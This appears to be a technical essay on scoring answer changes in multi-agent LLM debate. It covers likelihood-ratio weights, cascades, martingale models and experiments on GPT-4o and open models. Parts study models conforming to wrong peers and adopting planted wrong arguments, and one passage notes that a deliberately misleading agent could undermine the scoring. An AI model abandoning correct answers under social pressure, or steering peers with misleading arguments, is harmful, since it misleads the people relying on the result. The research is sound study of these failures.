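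The score extends a theorem by Nitzan and Paroush, described in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013), about experts who each vote once between two answers. If the experts err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, no rule makes fewer errors than a weighted vote in which an expert who is right with probability *p* has the weight log [*p*/(1 − *p*)]. At *p* = 0.7 that weight is 0.85. Keeping an answer adds 0.29 to the weight, and leaving it subtracts 0.69. Leaving has the larger effect because most agents stay whether they are right or wrong, so staying does less to distinguish them.

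When all agents are equally accurate, they get equal weight, so the best rule is a plain majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves this for any number of options, in a model where an agent that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. A rule that beats a majority vote over independent initial answers must therefore use something more, such as differences in ability between agents or information from the answer changes.

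The log-ratio score can favor opposite answers for the same record, depending on *p*. Consider four agents that begin with A, A, A and B and end with A, B, B and B. The agent that stayed on A and the one that stayed on B cancel out, which leaves two moves from A to B. At *p* = 0.7, each move multiplies the odds of A by 7/6, so A has a 58% probability of being right. At *p* = 0.5, each move doubles the odds of B, so B has an 80% probability of being right. Free-MAD and a final-round vote both choose B at either value of *p*.

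With four options, the evidence for the adopted answer is even weaker. If *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.5 and errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, a move from A to B favours A over B by 7 to 3.

### Fixed points and fitted weights

Cui and colleagues use the same Free-MAD weights for every model and every set of questions. With two candidate answers and one debate round, changing an answer always counts in favor of the new one, but only a quarter as much as keeping an answer counts in favor of it (7.5 points versus 30).

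With leaving rates of 0.2 and 0.4, that proportion is correct if about 62% of initial answers are right. If only half are right, a move should count 2.4 times as much as a stay. If more than two thirds are right, a move should count for the answer the agent left. The share of initial answers that are right affects only the weight of the initial votes. When that share is 70%, the log-ratio score is a weighted vote with 57% of the weight on the initial votes and 43% on the final ones, while Free-MAD puts 37.5% on the initial votes.

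An answer change can also deserve no weight. In the idealised debate of Choi and colleagues, corrective and harmful changes cancel out on average when an agent's belief equals the mean belief of its peers. With two candidate answers, a change then favours neither.

*SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards agents for keeping their answers. It shows an agent a disagreeing peer's response and records whether the agent keeps its answer. The agent's "survival rate" is the number of times it kept its answer minus the number of times it changed, divided by the number of challenges. Keeping an answer is evidence for it only if agents leave wrong answers more readily than right ones, which is the same condition that scoring departures relies on.

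In tests where six agents debated olympiad mathematics problems, the agent with the highest survival rate was right 68–78% of the time when two of the six had begun with the right answer, and 47–49% when only one had. The best of three measures of confidence taken before the debate did 15 to 23 percentage points worse. These results suggest that, for the two models tested, wrong agents abandoned their answers more readily than right ones. Ranking agents on the same question avoids part of the base-rate problem, since it requires only that *b* exceed *a*. But deciding whether to trust the top-ranked agent requires the base rate. These figures also come from problems on which at least one agent was known to be right.

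The survival rate also uses fixed weights, counting a kept answer and a changed one equally. With the leaving rates used here, one change should outweigh two kept answers. The survival rate also gives an agent that has survived one challenge the same score as one that has survived five. If the challenges were independent, surviving five would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 4.2, compared with 1.3 for surviving one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong agents may also keep their answers, because they are overconfident or their peers argue badly.

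### Where the assumptions fail

The log-ratio score requires a known base rate, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. In the tests by Hao and colleagues, a single copy of GPT-4o was right on 75% of all questions, but on the questions where the five copies disagreed, only 37% of initial answers were right. With a likelihood ratio of 2, an abandoned answer would be wrong 40% of the time if the base rate were 75%, and 77% of the time if it were 37%. The lower base rate is the relevant one for debate, since agents have something to debate mainly when they disagree. Even that figure is an average, and a question that nearly every agent gets wrong has a much lower base rate.

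The base rate also changes during a debate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, built a similar model for a single model that repeatedly revises its answer. In the notation used here, accuracy after *t* rounds is

*L* − (1 − *a* − *bc*)ᵗ × (*L* − *p*), where *L* = *bc*/(*a* + *bc*)

With two options and the leaving rates 0.2 and 0.4, *L* is two thirds. Accuracy that starts at 90% falls to 76% and then to about 70%, while accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 60% and then 64%. When accuracy starts at 90%, 18% of abandoned answers are wrong in the first round and 39% in the second, although the leaving rates stay the same. As accuracy approaches two thirds, the abandoned answer and its replacement become equally likely to be correct. A score that uses fixed weights, or the initial base rate in every round, does not account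 for this shift.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the rates stay constant from round to round. They found this to be nearly true for Llama3-8B, and their predicted accuracy curves fitted well in tests on a range of models and tasks. But in their setup, the model revised each answer based only on the previous one. In a debate, agents also see their peers' answers, which change from round to round, so an agent may have four reasons to leave its answer in one round and none in the next.

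The leaving rates also vary between settings. Hao and colleagues found that models changed between 12% and 74% of their answers without any peer information. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same initial answers and found that more forceful instructions to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty with diagnostic tests. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that a test's error rates are independent of how common the disease is only if nothing but the disease affects the result. The equivalent condition for debate would be that nothing but an answer's correctness affects whether an agent leaves it.

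A practitioner can estimate the rates on questions with known answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) does this for self-correction by having a model repeatedly answer the same question and revise its answer, then counting how often it keeps a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one. The estimates may be poor when the sample is small. If none of the right agents in the sample leaves, the estimate of *a* is zero, and every later departure counts as proof that the abandoned answer was wrong. Berend and Kontorovich discuss the same problem for experts whose estimated accuracy is 0 or 1, and note that no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies.

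The least realistic assumption is that agents change their answers independently, given the truth. In most debates, the agents read almost the same messages. The early commitment that *Who Convinced Whom?* reports for Qwen3.5-9B also appears in two other models. Llama-3.1-8B had settled on its new answer before writing any reasoning in 52% of its changes in debate and 35% in solitary reflection. The figures for Gemma-4-E4B were 49% and 13%. If agents often decide as soon as they read their peers' messages, one persuasive message may well move several of them at once. At *p* = 0.5, three independent moves from A to B favour B by 8 to 1. If one message caused all three moves, and the other two agents would have followed the first whichever answer was correct, the moves favour B by only 2 to 1.

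Agents' answers can be correlated even when the agents exchange no messages. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that separate samples from one model are correlated because some questions are harder for it than others. If the correlation between any two votes is *ρ*, *N* votes are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so four votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6. In the model of shared errors in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes.

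Observers can test for dependence if they have labelled questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how often each model in a panel makes each kind of error at different levels of difficulty. It then simulates panels whose members make those errors independently and compares the simulated majority vote with the real one. If the real vote is less accurate, the gap reflects dependence beyond what difficulty explains. Observers could apply the same method to answer changes by simulating agents that leave their answers independently at the measured rates.

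An agent set up to mislead the others can undermine all of these assumptions, because whoever controls it can choose which answers it keeps or abandons and can influence when the honest agents abandon theirs.

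## What the order of answers adds to the final vote

If an agent reasons perfectly and forgets nothing, its latest belief reflects all the evidence it has seen. Suppose A and B are equally likely at first. A clue that is right 60% of the time points to A, and then an independent clue that is right 80% of the time points to B. The agent answers A, then B, ending 73% confident in B. If both clues had pointed to B, it would have ended 86% confident. The final belief already accounts for the first clue, so an observer who knows it gains nothing from learning the earlier belief.

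Debate records usually contain answers, though, and an answer shows only which option the agent thinks is more likely. Both of these agents end on B, and only the earlier A shows that one of them had mixed evidence. The order of answers therefore provides some of the information missing from the final answer, which is why the model of a single change gave less weight to an agent that changed its answer than to one that kept the same one.

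In a group, the agents' final beliefs also rest on shared evidence. If four agents pool all their evidence and each then gives B an 85% chance, the observer should give B 85% too. Treating the four beliefs as independent would count the same evidence four times and put the odds of B at about 1,000 to 1. The initial answers avoid this problem because each agent answered alone.

### How a stated opinion reveals evidence

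*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two rational agents who start with the same prior probabilities, receive different private information, and take turns stating how probable they think some event is. Each statement reveals something about the speaker's private information, because the listener can rule out every situation in which the speaker would have given a different number. If there are finitely many possible situations, the agents reach the same probability after finitely many statements.

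Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis returned to the theorem four decades later in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). The following example is from that paper, with the probabilities rescaled to whole numbers. There are 80 equally likely cases, and the agents must judge whether the actual case is a "yes". The first agent knows only the actual case's row, and the second knows only its column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
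|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | none | 24 no |
| Row 2 | none | 3 yes | 9 no |
| Row 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | none |

Suppose the case is in the top left cell. The first agent knows that 9 of the 36 cases in row 1 are yes, so it states one quarter. That share is the same in every row, so the second agent learns nothing. The second agent knows that 9 of the 36 cases in column 1 are yes, so it also states one quarter. The second agent would have been certain in either of the other columns, so the first agent can infer that the case is in column 1. Nine of the 12 remaining cases are yes, so the first agent moves to three quarters. The second agent can then rule out row 3, where the first agent would have been certain of a no, and it also moves to three quarters.

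If the record included only the answer each agent thought more likely, both agents would appear to start on "no" and switch to "yes", though neither had argued for "yes". Both changes are reasonable, but the two final answers rest on the same evidence, so together they make "yes" only 75% likely.

Agents that exchange opinions can also agree without using everything they know. Suppose two agents each see a different fair coin and must judge whether the coins match. Each states 50% whatever it sees, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although together they have the answer. The 1982 paper shows that such cases are rare, and that one exchange almost always leads to the same belief as pooling all the information. But this result depends on the agents stating exact probabilities, which reveal much more than a choice of A or B.

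The 2023 paper proves that any finite record of opinions could come from two perfectly rational agents, unless one agent claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. For example, two rational agents could produce a record in which one stays at three quarters while the other repeats one quarter several times and then suddenly gives way. An observer therefore cannot prove from the record alone that an agent who keeps its opinion is stubborn, or that one who changes it is reasoning badly. However, the theorem shows only that some private information would explain the record, though that information may be very unlikely.

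### One expert and three weaker agents

Suppose four agents choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the agents err independently. One agent is right 95% of the time and answers B. The other three are each right 60% of the time and answer A. The first agent's answer gives odds of 19 to 1 for B, while the other three answers together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, to 1 for A. Dividing 19 by 3.4 gives combined odds of about 5.6 to 1 for B, or a probability of 85%.

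| What the agents know | Initial answers | Final answers | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable each agent is | B, A, A, A | B, B, B, B | 85% |
| Nothing, so they treat all as equals | B, A, A, A | A, A, A, A | 85% |

If the agents can judge one another's reliability, all three should end up at B, and the changes point towards the answer that is probably right. If they treat everyone as equal, the outnumbered expert moves to A, and the changes point away from B. The initial votes are the same in both cases, but an observer who trusts the changes will be right 85% of the time in the first case and 15% of the time in the second.

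An observer who knew the four reliabilities could calculate the 85% from the initial answers, and the changes would add nothing. An observer who doesn't know the reliabilities can use the changes as a clue to how much the agents trust one another, but this helps only if the agents judge reliability well.

Treating all agents as equal improves average accuracy in this group. If an agent changes its answer only when the other three agree on a different one, average accuracy rises from 69% to 77%, because the agent that gives way is more often one of the weaker ones. The expert is alone against the other three on only about 7% of questions, but it is usually right on those, and the debate removes its answer. A debate can therefore make agents more accurate overall while eliminating the correct minority that an observer hopes to find.

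### What holding out can show

Now suppose that the dissenter reads the three opposing answers, knows that each opponent is right 60% of the time, and still answers B. If it weighs the evidence rationally, its private evidence must favour B by more than the 3.4 to 1 that the others provide for A, which corresponds to a reliability above about 77%. An observer who doesn't know the dissenter's reliability can therefore infer from its unchanged answer that B is more likely than A, even after counting the opposing votes.

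This is a good argument for scoring persistence, and it gives more credit for holding out against strong opposition than against weak opposition. If the three opponents were each independently right 70% of the time, the dissenter would need evidence that was about 93% reliable to hold out. If the three were copies that always made the same mistakes, their answers would be worth one vote. If those copies were 60% accurate, the dissenter's evidence would need to be only slightly more than 60% reliable.

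The argument fails if the agent never changes its answer, because it will then hold out on B whatever its peers say. If it is right 60% of the time and three equally accurate agents oppose it, B has a 31% chance of being right, the same as before it held out.

An observer usually can't tell whether an agent that holds out is an expert or just unresponsive. Suppose half of such agents are experts who are right 95% of the time, and half are unresponsive agents who are right 60% of the time. The unresponsive agents end up alone against three weaker agents on 12.5% of questions, compared with 7.2% for the experts. A dissenter that holds out therefore has only about a 50% chance of being right, so one unresponsive agent per expert is roughly enough to cancel the experts' strong evidence. With three unresponsive agents per expert, the chance falls to 39%.

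A long standoff makes the rational explanation less plausible. If the other three know that the dissenter has weighed their answers properly, they can infer from its first refusal to switch that its evidence is stronger than theirs combined, and they should move to B in the next round. If all four agents repeat their answers for several rounds, at least one of them is not reasoning this way or does not expect the others to. Each repetition after the first should therefore get much less credit, perhaps none.

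### Changes that repeat old evidence

A large movement towards one answer may reflect very little evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this with a model in which people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something. Adopting is equally likely to be a good or a bad choice. Each person has an independent private signal about which it is, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. Banerjee independently modelled this kind of herding in the same year.

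Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time. The first person follows their signal, so everyone can infer what it was. If the first person adopts, the second also adopts when their own signal is favourable. When it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

If both adopt, the third person knows that the first had a favourable signal and that the second probably did. Together, the two choices make the odds 12 to 7 in favour of adoption. An unfavourable signal would only reduce these odds to 8 to 7, so the third person adopts regardless of their signal. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice, faces the same odds of 12 to 7, and also adopts. The same is true of everyone who follows. In this situation, called an informational cascade, people rationally ignore their private signals, so their choices no longer reveal them.

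After ten people have adopted, the odds that they are right are still only 12 to 7, a 63% chance. An observer who treated the ten choices as independent would put the chance at 98%. In this model, a cascade begins within the first ten people more than 99.9% of the time, and about 37% of cascades are wrong. By comparison, a majority vote over eleven independent signals would be right 75% of the time.

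A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on little evidence. If somebody published one contrary signal that was right 70% of the time, the next person would go back to following their own signal, so a sudden reversal by many people may have one small cause. A wrong start would be less serious if everyone could see all the earlier signals as well as the choices, since enough contrary signals would eventually change people's behaviour.

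Multi-agent debate differs from the cascade model because all the agents first answer alone, so no initial answer is an imitation. Agents also exchange reasons, which may reveal evidence that their answers don't. The model is closer to debates in which agents speak in turn. But later answer changes in an ordinary debate can also repeat old evidence, as answers in a cascade do.

Suppose four agents, each known to be right 60% of the time, answer A, A, A and B. The dissenter then switches to A only because A has the majority. The chance that A is right is 69% both before and after the switch, because the switch depends only on votes that were already counted. Treating the unanimous final answers as four independent votes would raise the figure to 84%. Free-MAD also increases A's lead when the dissenter switches, although the switch adds no new evidence about the question.

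In the expert example, the three moves to B were informative because the agents knew who was reliable and the observer did not. A change of answer provides new evidence only to the extent that the agent used information the observer hasn't already counted.

### A debate in which belief does not drift

Choi and colleagues describe an idealised debate that adds no new information at all. Each agent has a number for each possible answer, which represents how strongly it believes that answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of the agent's numbers. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself.

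Suppose there are two options and four identical agents, each with strength 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so the group gives 2.4 right answers on average. After reading all four answers, an agent has an average strength of 5.4 out of 9 for the right answer, which is again 60%. In any one debate, its belief in the right answer can rise to 78% if all four answers were right or fall to 33% if none were, but the average over many debates stays at 60%. Such a process is called a martingale.

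The average stays the same because the peers' answers are random samples of a belief that the agent already shares. The agent treats them as new evidence, but they contain no new information about the question.

Scoring the changes cannot improve on the original answers here. Because average accuracy stays constant, corrective changes (wrong to right) are on average as common as harmful ones (right to wrong). Over many debates, an adopted answer is therefore right no more often than an abandoned one. With two options, each is right half the time. With more options, lateral changes (wrong to wrong) lower both shares equally.

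A vote over the initial answers can still be useful. Choi and colleagues prove that if the agents are identical and their most likely answer is the right one, a large enough group will almost certainly choose it by vote, even if each agent is right less than half the time. By the same reasoning, the vote will almost certainly fail if a wrong answer is the most likely. A correct minority needs help on such questions, but on average the debate doesn't provide any.

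When identical agents all read one another, each agent's belief stays the same on average, but it may drift if each agent reads only some of the others or if their beliefs differ. Choi and colleagues show that if every agent reads all the others and their beliefs have equal total strength, the group's average belief still doesn't drift, even though individual beliefs may.

In the expert example, the expert starts with a 95% belief in the right answer, the other three start with 60%, and everyone has a total strength of 10. After one round, the expert's average belief falls to 87.5%, while the others' rises to 62.5%. The group's average stays at 68.75% because the net harm from the expert's changes equals the combined net gain from the others' changes.

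This balance depends on how easily the expert changes its belief. If the expert's total strength is 30, its belief falls only to 92%, and the group's average rises to about 70%. If its total strength is 2, its belief falls to 77.5%, and the group's average drops to 66%. Debate helps in this model when the agents with better answers are harder to persuade, and that same condition makes persistence worth scoring.

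Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it in every later round. With five debate rounds and a small Qwen model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for a vote over the initial answers. But this version requires knowing the right answers in advance. A practical version, in which agents kept answers that matched the previous majority, reached only 75%. Persistence helped when the agents that persisted were right, but agreement with the majority was a poor way to identify those agents.

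The evidence that real debates have no drift is mixed. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds. For Qwen, it changed by about one percentage point or less on four of the seven benchmarks, but fell by more than four points on two others and from 49% to 40% on formal logic. These figures begin after the first exchange, when much of the change may already have happened. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, while the five debaters averaged 54% after one round. Unless something else explains the gap, the first exchange of the debate lowered accuracy considerably.

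The results of a more direct test matched the theory more closely. Choi and colleagues reran the next round of the formal logic questions five times from the same starting point, with each agent reading only some of the other agents' responses. For both models, average accuracy across the reruns was within about two points of the accuracy before the round.

### When confidence tracks correctness

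Zhu and colleagues reply that debate can improve belief if agents state their confidence and give confident peers more weight. They keep the counting model but have each agent add a peer's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, instead of one for every answer. Suppose 60% of answers are right, with a confidence of 0.8 for right answers and 0.4 for wrong ones. Right answers then receive three quarters of the total weight on average, which moves belief towards the right answer. In such a debate, corrective changes outnumber harmful ones on average, and adopted answers are right more often than abandoned ones.

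The theorem assumes that the agents are identical and all read one another. It also assumes that right answers carry more confidence on average than wrong ones, and that agents give more weight to more confident peers. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the upward drift disappears, and if agents are more confident when wrong, belief can drift downward.

The condition on average confidence isn't quite enough, because the published proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. In one counterexample, two agents each have strength 1 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. Wrong answers always carry a confidence of 0.5, while right answers carry 1 or 0.1 with equal chance, for a higher average of 0.55. The expected belief in the right answer still falls slightly, from 50% to 49.8%. The conclusion does hold under the stronger condition that, for any level of confidence,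 right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed it.

Language models do not meet this condition reliably without additional training. Zhu and colleagues randomly paired right and wrong answers from a set of hard questions and measured how often the right answer carried more confidence. The figure was 58% for Qwen and 64% for Llama, compared with 50% for chance. Training the models to state their confidence more accurately raised it to about 75% for both. A second round of training rewarded the agents for being right in debate as well as for accurate confidence.

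With this training, debate beat a vote over initial answers by an average of about 1 percentage point for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama across six benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from the training itself. When both groups started with deliberately varied answers and had been trained to debate, the group trained to use confidence did better by 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

One printed example suggests that agents may also improve for other reasons. The question was which phase the moon is in when it sets at noon, and the right answer is third quarter. The agent first answered full moon, with a confidence of 3 out of 10. Only one peer had the right answer, with a confidence of 2, and adding up the confidence behind each answer would have favoured full moon. The agent still switched to third quarter because it found that peer's reasoning stronger, and it raised its confidence to 8.

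Even when confidence tracks correctness and an observer can read it, weighting the initial answers by confidence is simpler than scoring changes. The changes add evidence only if agents notice something in one another's reasoning beyond what their confidence shows. The confidence result is no reason to trust changes in an ordinary debate, where agents don't state their confidence and nobody has checked whether better-informed agents are harder to persuade.

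## Experiments that compare changes with and without peers

Testing whether agents with right answers are harder to sway requires questions with known answers and a record of how often the same agents change their answers without reading peers' responses. Hao and colleagues collected both in an experiment that they published in June 2026 and later revised. Agents with wrong answers changed them almost twice as often as agents with right answers, whether they read peers' responses or reconsidered alone.

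### The same agents in three conditions

Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects from MMLU-Pro. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, eight of which lacked second-round records. The remaining 1,040 questions gave 5,200 pairs of one copy and one question. Each pair is called an "agent" below.

Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same initial answer. One prompt included only the agent's own previous answer, another added the other four agents' answers, and the third also added their reasoning. Every prompt ended with the same request to reconsider the question.

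| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Its own previous answer | 36.98% | 42.17% |
| Its own and its peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% |
| The same, with the peers' reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% |

Accuracy before reconsidering was 36.88%.

The no-peer control, a call without peers' answers, shows how many of the answer changes in a debate would have happened anyway. Of the 2,436 agents that changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers, 1,342 had also changed alone, though not always to the same answer. Accuracy rose by 9.0 percentage points when agents read their peers' reasoning, and reconsidering alone accounts for 5.3 of those points.

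The control is less reliable as a test of any single change. By subtraction, 1,094 agents changed their answers when they saw their peers' answers but not when they were alone, while 581 did the opposite. If the agents had only been wavering, these numbers would be about equal, so some of the 1,094 changes are probably wavering too. Overall, seeing peers' answers changed an additional 10% or so of the agents' answers.

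The rate of answer changes in the control also depends on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Models change many answers even when peers provide no useful information. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the messages of six scripted peers, and the models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure. *The Cost of Consensus* adds a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to separate the effect of what peers write from the effect of a longer prompt.

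### Which answers the agents left and adopted

Hao and colleagues sorted the changes into groups that do not overlap. The percentages in the table are arithmetic from their counts.

| When the agent changed | Harmful | Corrective | Lateral | Abandoned answer wrong | Adopted answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When asked again alone | 452 | 727 | 744 | 76% | 38% |
| Not alone, but to a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 295 | 349 | 316 | 69% | 36% |
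| Only on seeing the reasoning, to a peer's answer | 166 | 146 | 175 | 66% | 30% |

Hao and colleagues do not report how often agents left right and wrong answers, but the counts also give these rates. Of the 5,200 initial answers, 1,918 were right and 3,282 wrong. Alone, agents abandoned 452 of the right answers (23.6%) and 1,471 of the wrong ones (44.8%), a likelihood ratio of 1.9 for leaving a wrong answer versus a right one. Among the agents that kept their answer when alone, 1,466 were right and 1,811 wrong. After seeing their peers' answers, 295 of those with right answers (20.1%) and 665 of those with wrong ones (36.7%) adopted a peer's answer, a ratio of 1.8.

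Following a peer was therefore no better a sign that an agent's initial answer was wrong than changing its answer alone. Both were real but modest evidence of error: changing alone raised the chance that the initial answer was wrong from 63% to 76%, and following a peer raised it from 55% to 69%.

Most of that 76% and 69% comes from the choice of questions, since when five agents disagree, at least one must be wrong. The five agents had answered nearly all of the questions left out of the second round unanimously, and about 85% of the initial answers to the omitted questions were right. If wrong agents had changed their answers 1.9 times as often as right ones on these questions too, only one in four abandoned answers would have been wrong.

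The adopted answers were right more often than the abandoned ones, but the margin was much larger when agents reconsidered alone. Those agents made 727 corrective changes and 452 harmful ones. Agents following a peer made 349 and 295, so always preferring the peer's answer to the one it replaced would have gained only 54 right answers from 960 changes. Among agents that left a wrong answer, 49% of those reconsidering alone and 52% of those following a peer reached the right one. By the formula for adopted answers, an adopted answer can almost never be more likely right than wrong with shares this close to one half.

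Agents that ignored their peers' answers and changed only in response to their arguments made slightly more harmful changes than corrective ones (166 to 146), though the gap could easily be chance. Wrong agents were still more likely to change than right ones, but the published counts only narrow the likelihood ratio to between about 1.7 and 2.2. Showing the reasoning nevertheless raised overall accuracy by 1.4 points, so that gain must have come almost entirely from agents that had already changed in one of the other conditions.

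Reading peers' reasoning did not make the group vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time at the start and 77.35% after agents reconsidered, whether alone or after reading their peers' reasoning. Compared with the vote after reconsidering alone, the vote after reading peers' reasoning changed from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on 107 others. Exchanging the reasoning took 57% more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

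### What the peers had to offer

Of the 1,811 wrong agents that kept their answer when alone, 891 had no peer with the right answer to copy, and only 205 had a majority of peers with the right answer.

Hao and colleagues tested the effect of peers' answers on 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when they had no peers. They constructed answers for four peers and varied how many were right.

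| Right answers among the four peers | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

When one peer was right, the other three all gave the same wrong answer, as they did when no peer was right. A lone right peer therefore raised accuracy by only 8.4 points. Whether these agents corrected themselves depended mostly on how many peers already had the right answer. The experiment included no agents that began with a right answer, so it did not measure a leaving rate for such agents.

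The next table makes that comparison using the ordinary second-round answers of agents that had kept their answer when alone. It gives the share of agents with the right answer that switched to a peer's wrong one, and the share of agents with a wrong answer that switched to the right one when at least one peer had it.

| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Right agents misled by answers | Right agents misled with reasoning | Wrong agents corrected by answers | Wrong agents corrected with reasoning |
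|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

After adjusting for these differences in support, Hao and colleagues found that correction was more common than harm, at about 33% versus 24% with answers only and 40% versus 32% with reasoning. The agents could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some degree when at least one agent had the right answer.

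The top row is the worst case for scoring. Of the 98 right agents that had no peer on their side and read the others' reasoning, 94 abandoned their answer. Even if every wrong agent in that position had done the same, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.959, or 1.04, so when an isolated agent abandons its answer, that is almost no evidence about whether the answer was right.

A move in the other direction, from a majority of four to a lone dissenter, is much better evidence. In cases where one of the two answers was right, 768 agents in a majority of four were right and 270 were wrong, so the dissenter was right 26% of the time. After seeing the answers, 48 of the right agents and 51 of the wrong ones moved to the dissenter's answer, so the dissenter was right in 52% of those moves. With reasoning, the dissenter was right in 40 of 90 moves, or 44%.

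This is the experiment's best support for using changes to find a correct minority, but it is weak. Only about one agent in ten made such a move, the dissenter was right in about half of those moves at best, and a real observer could not exclude the questions on which both answers were wrong.

Tests with scripted peers show that an answer change can provide no evidence about whether the original answer was right. When the six peers in Qu and colleagues' tests split, with three giving the right answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one, right agents changed 15.6% of their answers and all agents together changed 33.9%, so wrong agents must have changed theirs more than twice as often as right ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, right agents changed 62.9% of their answers and all agents together changed 63.0%. Wrong agents must then have changed their answers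 about as often as right ones, so a change was no evidence that the original answer was wrong.

The sign reversed for one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, agents that were right changed 95.5% of their answers, compared with 87.6% for all agents together, so agents that were wrong changed less often. This is probably because some of them already held the peers' answer and had no reason to change. In such a group, an agent leaving its answer is evidence that the answer was correct.

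The number of peers matters for other models too. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with scripted peers. On MMLU, which is related to MMLU-Pro but easier, one wrong peer drew the models away from 11.2% of their right answers, and a unanimous group of four drew them away from 22.8%. On short factual questions without answer options, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%.

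### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

If agents followed only sound arguments, the spread of an answer through a group would be good evidence for it. Hao and colleagues tested how much the way a wrong answer is presented affects whether an agent adopts it. They chose 500 cases, covering 100 questions, in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The prompt gave the right answer as the agent's own previous answer, and a single peer offered a wrong one.

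| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that did not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The figures are the shares of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. All three models did so more often after a specific wrong argument than after generic remarks that the option fitted the overall context and had no evident flaws. Compared with a bare claim of correctness, the generic remarks made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer, made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, and had no clear effect on Qwen3-Plus.

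Hao and colleagues picked cases where they expected harm, so these rates are not estimates of what happens in ordinary debates. In 247 of the 500 cases, the "previous answer" in the prompt also differed from GPT-4o's real initial answer, and in 193 of those the real initial answer matched the peer's. Some of GPT-4o's apparent adoption may therefore be a return to its initial answer. The differences between presentations are more informative than the rates themselves, though in a second version of the test, with other materials, generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption by only 2 points over the bare answer.

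Because the design of this experiment made every adoption a mistake, it can't provide a likelihood ratio. It does show that when an agent changes its answer after reading an argument, the argument may still be bad.

### Predicting changes and discouraging them

A score for answer changes would work better if an observer could tell good changes from bad ones in advance. Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which of the 5,200 agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available after the initial round, such as the agent's confidence, the length of its reasoning and how many peers agreed with it.

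The model's AUC was 0.804 for predicting any adoption of a peer's answer, but only 0.661 for predicting harmful adoption. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen agent that adopted a peer's answer than to a randomly chosen agent that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A further test covered only the 1,466 agents that were right and had kept their answer when working without peers. The peers' votes predicted which of these agents would be misled about as well as all the available information did (0.789 against 0.784). Confidence and the other features unrelated to the votes predicted this no better than chance (0.479). Whether a right agent changed its answer depended on the number of peers on each side, which an observer already knows from counting the initial votes.

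Hao and colleagues then reran the 20% of agents most likely to follow a peer, adding an instruction to change an answer only if they could identify a concrete reason, not merely because others disagreed. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 points, corrective ones by 2.1 and lateral ones by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +2.0, so the instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy.

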